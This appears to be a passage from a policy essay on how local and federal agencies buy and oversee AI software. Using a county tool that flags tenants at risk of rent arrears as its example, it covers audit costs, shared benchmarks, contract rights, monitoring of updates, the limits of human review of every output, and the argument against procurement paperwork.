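Cost is a further obstacle for small buyers, because an audit takes about the same work whether the customer has 4,000 tenants or 400,000. Suppose an audit of the arrears software costs $40,000. A single county probably wouldn't pay that for a tool that suggests 19 calls a week, but 20 counties could pay $2,000 each. Each county would still need its own pilot, because the audit wouldn't cover its tenants.

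The General Services Administration already evaluates chatbots for federal agencies through USAi, a platform that gives them access to several companies' chatbots. It runs the same tests on leading models and repeats them over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. City employees said that vendors were hard to compare because there was no standard test data for public services. Shared tests like these could help local governments compare them, though they wouldn't show whether a chatbot answers questions about a particular county's rent rules correctly.

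Agencies could also share what they learn from using a product, but GAO found that the four agencies it examined did not systematically record those lessons. Veterans Affairs recorded none from the suicide-risk software, although it had several other AI purchases with a similar purpose. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told a vendor that its model, which assesses disaster damage from aerial images, had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They did not document this feedback, so colleagues elsewhere using the same contract might not have learned of it. All four agencies have agreed to change their policies.

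### Contract rights, updates and monitoring

Most of these checks depend on rights that the buyer has to secure before signing. The emergency agency also bought software to help write plans for reducing disaster damage. It used an existing contract to save time, so it couldn't require the vendor to test the software after the purchase.

A general right to audit may not be enough either. *Fairness Theatre* cites earlier research in which such rights were often ineffective because the systems were complex and vendors did not cooperate fully. The housing office would do better to specify what it may test, what data the vendor must supply and by when. An exit right has little value if the office can't work without the software, so the office should keep a simple rule ready, such as calling everyone who paid late twice last year.

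The contract should also require notice of updates. TAIRC recommends that the buyer and vendor agree in advance which changes require a new test, since a new filter or data source can alter results even if the product's name stays the same. Federal guidance encourages agencies to secure the ability to return to the earlier version if a new one performs worse. The housing office can prepare for updates by keeping the 4,000 records from its pilot and continuing to withhold the outcomes from the vendor. When a new version arrives, the office can use it to score the same tenants again and review every flag that has changed.

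Cheap purchases are likely to get the least testing. The Open Contracting Partnership recommends trial environments for innovative purchases, but its specific advice for purchases below a price threshold covers security documents, service levels and costs. This advice saves time, but many of the AI tools in the city interviews were bought below such a threshold.

Once the software is in use, the office can compare its results with the documented ones. The office expects about 19 flags a week, or 75 in four weeks. If flags arrive independently, the four-week total should usually fall between 58 and 92. A total of 110 would be a reason to check the ledger feed and ask the vendor about updates, months before the office knows who has fallen behind. The rise in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic was a similar warning.

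Correct flags are harder to monitor because the office is trying to prevent the outcome that the software predicts. Suppose 102 of the 486 flagged tenants would have fallen behind, and calls prevent half of those cases. The ledger will show only 51 cases, and precision will appear to have dropped from 21% to 10%. An office that compared this with the vendor's figure might abandon software that was working well. Officers can reduce the problem by recording at each call whether the tenant was already in difficulty. Not calling a random group of flagged tenants would give a clearer answer, but it would withhold help from some people who need it.

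### When a person reviews every output

Buyers and vendors sometimes rely on the simpler safeguard of having a person review every output before anyone acts on it. TAIRC argues that this deserves credit only if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to intervene. The vendor has to supply some of that information. A housing officer needs to know that only about one flag in five is likely to be right, that the software can't score new tenants, and what it counts as arrears. Without these facts, she may treat each flag as a finding and think she needs a strong reason to reject it.

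Even trained reviewers often fail to correct a system. Biased models misled clinicians in the experiment on breathing failure, and doctors' reviews did little to reduce the racial disparity that Obermeyer and colleagues found. Clinical staff did overrule AI in the Texas Medicare pilot, but the approval figures alone don't show whether the staff were right.

Reviewers also can't correct mistakes they never see. *Fairness Theatre* gives the example of a struggling international student whom the model rates as likely to succeed. He isn't on any adviser's list, so careful review of those lists won't help him.

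In the county, officers would see the 486 tenants the software flagged, but the 58 it missed would be among the other 3,514. Checking all 3,514 records at five minutes each would take 293 hours, and officers would check about 60 records for each missed tenant they found. Reviewing a random sample of 200 would take under 17 hours but would probably include only three or four of the missed tenants. Review can therefore reduce needless calls, but it does little about missed tenants unless officers also check records the software didn't flag.

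The office should test its reviewers as well as the software, because a 98% approval rate, for example, wouldn't show whether they had read the flags. It could mix past tenants' cases with known outcomes into their work and count how often they reject wrong flags and how often they reject correct ones.

### The case against more paperwork

Some people think demands for documents make AI purchases worse. In a White House statement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time what the agency is buying is no longer innovative.

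Documentation also takes small vendors more time per customer. If a full set of documents takes 200 hours to write, that is 40 hours per customer for a vendor with five customers and 24 minutes for one with 500. The large vendor may also have lawyers and specialist writers, so a buyer that scores documents could reward company size instead of product quality.

Tests give small vendors another way to compete, because a small company with a good model could win even with a short brochure. NAIAC (2023), the US government's advisory committee on AI, suggested inviting vendors, including small and minority-owned businesses, to demonstrate their products on a realistic task. An agency could then base its decision on the results. For the arrears software, the county could give three vendors the same past records and compare what each product flags.

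This objection is strong against long questionnaires, especially when nobody at the buyer can interpret the answers, but weaker against documentation in general. Veterans Affairs officials blamed the delays on market research and contract approvals, and did not mention model cards. GAO's review also shows a risk of moving too fast. Maven's early contracts lacked clear written requirements, and officials found that they couldn't hold vendors to what they were supposed to deliver. The officials have since added performance requirements to later contracts.

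Tests can also favour large vendors, since a small company may not be able to afford an unpaid pilot for every county that asks. The housing office could pay each finalist a modest fee and ask for one page instead of a full file. That page would define arrears, list the inputs and exclusions, and identify the version. The office needs those facts to set up a fair test, and a vendor that has built its product carefully should be able to supply them within a day.
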